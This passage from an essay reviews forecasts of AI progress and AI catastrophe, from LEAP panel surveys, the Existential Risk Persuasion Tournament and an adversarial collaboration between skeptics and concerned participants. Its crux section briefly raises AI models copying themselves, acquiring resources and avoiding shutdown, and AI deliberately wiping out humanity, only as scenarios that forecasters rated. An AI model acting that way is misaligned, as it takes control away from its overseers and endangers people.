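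Across the panel's forecasts, 49% of the spread came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. So even if the experts all agreed on a central forecast, about half of the spread would remain unless they also became surer of it.

### Forecasting what the panel will think

Some of the questions can't be settled by any outside source. For one of these, in the first wave, the institute described a slow, a middle and a rapid scenario for what AI would be capable of by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

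No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so the institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The institute can score the forecasts by asking the panel to choose at that point.

The average expert gave 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances that each scenario would be the closest match. Readers soon objected on an online forum that the experts had been asked for a share of votes, not a probability.

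The two can differ a good deal. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. These beliefs could lead to three different answers. The average share of votes, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 26%, which is the best answer if the institute scores by squared error. The most likely share is 10%. A panelist who misread the question and gave the chance of rapid progress would write 20%.

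A panelist's belief is just as hard to infer from their answer. A panelist who answers 25% may think that rapid progress has a one-in-four chance and that the panel will agree unanimously on whether it happened. Another who gives the same answer may be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in the paper and its online announcement, which now give the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. Its researchers defended the question itself, saying they wanted something they could score and trusted the later judgment of the whole panel more than any one member's. They also argued that the mistake had little effect on the paper's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That seems right, since the gap between the panel and the company leaders appears in other forecasts too.

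But the new wording can't correct the answers already given. At least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that they had given a plain probability, and if the institute's own researchers mixed up the two quantities, other panelists probably did too. The 23% is therefore an average of answers to at least two different questions, in unknown proportions.

One of the critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress to be the lowest option and might have biased the answers toward faster progress. A researcher at the institute replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The researcher added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the level the scenario described.

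A later complaint came from Good Judgment, which supplies LEAP's superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the institute's summary of wave 5, in which panelists forecast when AI would beat the institute's own forecasting benchmark, and argues that the full report is much more nuanced. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in how people see that contest, but both disputes are reasons to check the wording of a LEAP question before quoting the result.

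### When the panel will agree that AGI exists

The AGI forecasts in wave 8, from April and May 2026, also depend on the panel's later opinion, but this time the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a probability. Its main definition of AGI sets the bar at the level of a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote in its summary sets it at top human performance. The footnote's test is harder in one respect, because the best person in a field can be far better than someone at the 90th percentile.

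The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying the conditional chance for each year by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| By the year | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the overall median at about 2057. The true curve probably reaches 62.5% slightly earlier, because it seems to be flattening. It takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%.

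The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 90%. Assuming agreement, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 60%, 20% and 50%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall chances for 2050 of 30%, 16% and 45%, with a median of 30%.

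The shortcut would be exact if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, so that those surest of AGI also expected it soonest. Their answers probably come fairly close to this, so 2057 should not be far off. The institute could check by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

The arrival of AGI is also different from a majority vote that it has arrived. Experts may take years to accept that a system qualifies, or they may accept an impressive system too soon. The institute has committed to only three years of surveys, so the panel may no longer exist to vote in 2057.

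### How the same people changed their minds

In Wave 8, the institute repeated an earlier question for the first time. In the summer of 2025, it had asked panelists to forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised this scale to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, adding up to 100%, from which an expected level can be calculated.

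About nine months later, the average expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters (264 people across the two groups). The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in the later survey.

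The average rose only slightly, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. Surveying two separate samples would have shown the small rise in the average, but not that about a quarter of the people had changed their forecasts this much.

The gap between superforecasters and experts also shrank by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Both groups had seen the same advances in AI, but the superforecasters may have had more to correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. However, the institute publishes its results, so panelists can see what the others think and adjust their answers. A standing panel may therefore move toward agreement even without new evidence, which makes a narrowing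 gap harder to interpret than it would be in two independent polls.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In wave 9, from May and June 2026, panelists forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years (more than 800 million people at today's population). They gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' forecasts without either assumption. All figures below are medians.

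| By the end of | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The 5% for 2100 is the same number that AI researchers gave AI Impacts for human extinction or a similar disempowerment, but the two forecasts cover different outcomes. LEAP's would include a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest in charge, which AI Impacts would not count, but exclude a permanent takeover by machines that killed no one, which AI Impacts would count.

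The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Some thought disasters on this scale would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of the world's population, which may partly explain why the panel considered the larger catastrophe so much less likely.

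The institute also compared the risk of catastrophe from AI with the risk from all causes. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person and then took the median, because dividing one group median by another can be misleading. The median share was about 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

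These shares depend partly on how people classify disasters. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated dangers besides AI as substantial risks of their own. Two people could expect the same pandemic, started by someone with an AI system's help, and disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

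The two kinds of future that the panelists compared can differ in many ways besides the speed of AI. Rapid progress is more likely in a world where rival countries are racing each other and regulation is weak, and these conditions could be dangerous in themselves. So the table doesn't show that rapid progress itself makes catastrophe five times as likely, or that slowing AI down would remove most of the danger.

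The panel's figures for 2100, 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, could arise even if the speed of progress had no effect on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance is 13% if countries race and 1% if they cooperate, whatever the speed. If countries race in three-quarters of the futures with rapid progress, the overall chance in those futures is 10%. If they race in only one in twelve of the futures with slow progress, the overall chance in those is 2%. In this example, slowing AI without ending the race would not reduce the chance of catastrophe.

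The experts did not have anything so extreme in mind. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society and governments less time to adapt. Some of the fivefold difference therefore probably reflects the effect they expect speed itself to have. To find out how much, the institute would have to ask about a specific change with everything else kept the same, such as a treaty that delays the most advanced systems by five years.

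In September 2026 the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median answers were a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100, two to three times the experts' figures. Individual answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute points out that an AI model had matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July. That is a good reason to take the models' forecasts for the next few months seriously, but it is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate, because neither people nor models have a track record over such long periods.

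### The benefits

Wave 10, from June and July 2026, covered the possible benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Life expectancy in the United States, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. These are also conditional comparisons. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would be what reduced deaths from the three diseases in the near term, since poverty and weak health systems are the main reasons so many people still die of them.

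If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice their recent rate. The median expert expected developing economies to grow by close to 6%, about their rate in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

The forecasters did not expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. In 2025, people worldwide rated their lives an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the speed of progress. Panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed this average either.

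In wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. So the public expects less from AI than the experts do and is also less positive about its effects. But nearly equal shares of experts (68%) and the public (67%) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

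## What happens when forecasters who disagree argue it out

LEAP's panelists write down their reasons but don't have to defend them against people who disagree. If experts differ because each knows something the others don't, their forecasts should converge once they share what they know. Researchers have tested this in several ways.

### The Delphi method

The best-known technique is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The organizers put a question to each expert separately. They then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median, the interquartile range and some of the reasons people gave, and ask the question again. After several rounds the answers usually settle. Because the summary is anonymous, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without confronting them openly, and people can change their minds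 without embarrassment.

The answers can also converge through conformity, as LEAP's may. The five imaginary researchers' dates for AGI ran from 2030 to 2120, with a median of 2045. If they learn the median and each moves halfway toward it to avoid standing out, the interquartile range shrinks from 35 years to 17.5, although nobody has offered a fact or an argument. Someone who saw only the last round would think the researchers largely agreed. One way to test for conformity is to give some groups a false summary of their answers and see whether their next answers move toward it.

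### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, kept the private first round and the feedback but also had participants argue with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that experts and superforecasters could converge on good forecasts by combining the experts' knowledge of the subjects with the superforecasters' skill at prediction.

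The tournament ran from June through October and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, mistakenly swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the four stages in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Everyone first forecast alone. Superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from various fields, and they all revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to engage with each other, and everyone was asked to revise again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants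 explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

The organizers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy, giving cash to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Accuracy about distant dates was harder to reward, as it is in LEAP. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give slow feedback as one reason why ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting such risks. For dates after 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts but were scored on how well they predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10%, but correctly guessed that the median superforecaster would say 0.4%, could score well without giving up the 10%. So the rule didn't directly reward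 conformity, though it did make participants think about other people's forecasts.

Hadshar reports these final medians for the risk from AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in population to below 5,000.

| By the end of | Catastrophe: AI experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
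|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, about twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a fifth of their figure for AI.

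Neither group was a random sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out, and that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Karger adds that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, while the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to participate.

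### Four months of argument

The median AI expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters also lowered their estimate slightly.

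It isn't clear that arguments moved the experts. Karger notes that the change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and that news during those months may have reassured some people. The AI specialists were also a small minority in the merged teams, so a few may have moved toward the majority view because they were outnumbered, as can happen in a Delphi study. Karger concludes that "persuasion was largely a wash" across the tournament as a whole.

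Some participants blamed the format. One had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed anyone's mind, and had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were forgotten, and never got to know teammates who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames." The anonymity that protects people in a Delphi study may therefore have made it harder to talk. Some arguments also made no progress because people disagreed about what counted as evidence. Karger recalls experts basing their forecasts on the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replying that this was only one philosopher's opinion.

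Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when there was no prospect of being proved wrong. In support, they report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were. This evidence is indirect, because someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still weigh the arguments fairly.

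The people who best predicted the others' forecasts gave lower risks themselves. The median forecast for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. This would be a reason to trust the lower numbers if skill at predicting other people's forecasts carried over to predicting the future, but nobody has shown that it does over such long periods. Superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had spent years talking to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions, so those results don't settle which group to trust either.

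### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

Critics of the XPT suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for worrying about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute chose the 22 participants. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the organizers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.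 Because the organizers picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century and questioned specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On the calls, they had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes.

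The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. After two months, the lowest estimate in the concerned group (2.4%) was still higher than the highest among the skeptics (2%).

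Most of these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other side's own. Skeptics knew that the concerned participants worried about instrumental convergence and careless companies, and the concerned participants knew that skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, which seems right, because a person can summarize an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants still complained that the other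 side had misunderstood them.

The difficulty of killing everyone doesn't explain much of the gap either. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups gave median probabilities of 32% and 1%.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers turned the best into forecasting questions, almost all about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was. The analysts could then calculate each participant's chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances of yes and no, have to average to that person's overall forecast.

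The strongest crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild." Here are the forecasts of two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
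| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A crux has a high "value of information" for someone who expects the answer to change their forecast a lot. A yes would raise Yael's forecast by 7.6 points and a no would lower it by 3.5. Weighted by how likely Yael thinks each answer is, the average change is almost five points. Blake's forecast would hardly change either way.

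The "value of discrimination" measures how much the answer should shrink the gap between two people's forecasts. The calculation needs a single probability of a yes, so the analysts use the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives about 22%. The gap would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 after a no, so the expected gap is 22% of 30.3 plus 78% of 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues score the change on a logarithmic scale, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%, and get a reduction of about 5%.

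Yael doesn't expect the gap to shrink. People with consistent beliefs can't expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, since they would then have reason to change it now. All of the expected convergence comes from Yael and Blake's disagreement about what METR will find. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% probability but falls to 20.9 using Blake's 15%, because Blake thinks Yael will probably be reassured.

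This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. A yes would raise the median skeptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. Agreement is therefore most likely to come from years passing without alarming results, which would make the concerned group a little less worried.

The answers to other questions would be expected to widen disagreements. A participant called Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Riley would lower that to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. A skeptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to lower their estimates that much, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

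Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk based on whether the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, whether the government required tests of AI systems before release, or whether AI became a partisan issue. Participants also disagreed about what explosive growth would imply for the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would be more worried, because AI would have to be very powerful, and eight would be less worried, mostly because people would evidently have kept it under control.

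Evidence could still bring the two sides together. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising that to 1% or above, so the skeptics could not have expected any question to change their forecasts by much. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions, and nobody asked them how they would react if several surprising things happened at once.

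### Why the gap persists

Rosenberg and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from deeper differences in worldview. One difference is the choice of base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived everything so far. The concerned group started from the extinction of other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often such extinctions had occurred, so the choice of base rate does affect forecasts. But we can't tell from history which comparison suits AI, and the rest of the evidence for this explanation comes from participants' own accounts of their reasoning.

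The two sides also differed in how far they trusted long arguments. Skeptics stressed that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are six such steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is under 2%. Some of the concerned group thought instead that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival depends on five precautions that each have an 80% chance of working, the risk is 67%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how two people can use the same arithmetic and reach very different estimates because they disagree about whether extinction or survival is the outcome that requires many things to happen.

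The crux forecasts give firmer evidence of this distrust. If careful thinkers came to agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. But a practical demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold. Each group also trusted its own kind of authority. For the skeptics, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. People may be following their friends, but they may also reason that if thinkers they respect have changed their minds, something important must have happened.

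In the XPT, participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics too. This may be because people differ in how fragile they think civilization is, or just because some are more willing than others to write down very small numbers.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The skeptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration gave nearly the same odds that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the most powerful systems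 widely.

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
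| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Going by the last row, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of disaster within a thousand years and the skeptics 30%. Karger concludes that both groups are worried but disagree strongly about the timing.

Timing is certainly a large part of the disagreement, and the XPT also supports this. In a survey after that tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The median expert put it at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while the median superforecaster put it at 1% and 3%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but little more than twice as high for 2200.

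But the two sides differ more than the thousand-year figures suggest, because those figures combine very different disasters. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group (4% against 2%) that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse. Many participants also warned against taking anyone's forecasts for the distant future too seriously.

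The two sides may be closer on what to do. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Before and after the XPT, the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of each, in both surveys. The superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only in the later survey, when dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers.

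## How the forecasts have fared, and how views have moved

Most of the projects that asked for forecasts to 2100 also asked about the next few years, and some of those short-term forecasts can now be checked. AI has also reached a few milestones that researchers had thought were decades away.

### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Three were about sets of test questions for AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension with long passages). Another was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned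 to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, especially the superforecasters. Someone who held the superforecasters' four probabilities and treated the questions as independent would put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 32,000. But a single general improvement in language models could decide all four questions, so the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The same calculations for the experts' probabilities give about 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The questions are so closely related that the results probably amount to one large surprise rather than four.

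The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected direct air capture to remove more than thirty times as much carbon dioxide as it did.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the recent trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but it didn't beat the rule that extends the trend either.

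### Milestones in mathematics

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years, or 2050. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved one. The median in the fourth survey, from December 2024, was slightly later, at about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, an OpenAI system seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and in November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about the distribution of prime numbers.

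AI Impacts asked when the task would become feasible, not when someone would do it. By that standard, AI arguably reached the milestone in 2025, which makes the error a little larger. The standard also makes it hard to show that a forecast was too optimistic, because a task that no lab has attempted may still be feasible.

A more general problem with scoring these milestones now is that most of the forecast dates lie in the future, so the only clear errors visible in 2026 are tasks that came early. A task that researchers expected in 2040 but that will take until 2060 looks the same today as one that is on schedule. If researchers had given each of 39 tasks a 10% chance of arriving by now, about four should have arrived, and a reader who noticed only those four would wrongly conclude that the researchers were too cautious.

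By the researchers' own numbers, even the result in mathematics had a small chance of coming this early. On the exponential curve used earlier as an example, a median of 27 years implies a 7% chance that the event happens in the first three years. A median of 2054, given in December 2024, implies about a 4% chance that it happens by September 2026. These chances are low, and the most natural reading is that researchers misjudged how hard mathematics would be for AI. But if the forecast was very spread out, a date that turns out decades wrong is weaker evidence of that than it sounds.

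### One outcome and calibration

LEAP's experts came much closer. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, since substantial help from AI is enough.

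The 60% forecast meant the event was more likely than not, and it happened. That one outcome doesn't show whether 60% was too low. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 60% of the events to which they give a 60% chance happen, so checking their calibration requires many forecasts. Even 25 unrelated questions would leave a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

One outcome can still show which forecaster did better this time. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, 30% scores 0.49 and 81% scores 0.04. But someone who answers 100% to every question would have scored a perfect zero here, so one result is a poor basis for choosing a forecaster.

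The event is stronger evidence for the optimist because it happened early. Suppose, for simplicity, that each expert thought the chance was the same in every year for fifteen years. Then a 60% chance by 2040 means about 6% for the first year, the optimist's 81% means about 10.5%, and the pessimist's 30% means about 2.4%. An event in the first year is therefore about 4.5 times as likely on the optimist's view as on the pessimist's, whereas an event at some point before 2040 is only 2.7 times as likely. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favor the optimist by more than four to one on this question.

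Panelists with low forecasts tended to argue that success on Olympiad problems, which a gifted student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, was little evidence that AI could solve problems that can take a whole career. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but it turned out to be wrong about how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

People who followed AI closely made better forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%.

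| | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
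| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, so some respondents had already seen more than half of the rise. On Cybench, several respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

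The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only about $19 billion.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge their forecasting, and because OpenAI sets the ratings, respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

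### LEAP's benchmarks and time horizons

LEAP's experts forecast much slower progress on some of the same kinds of tests. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by then. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

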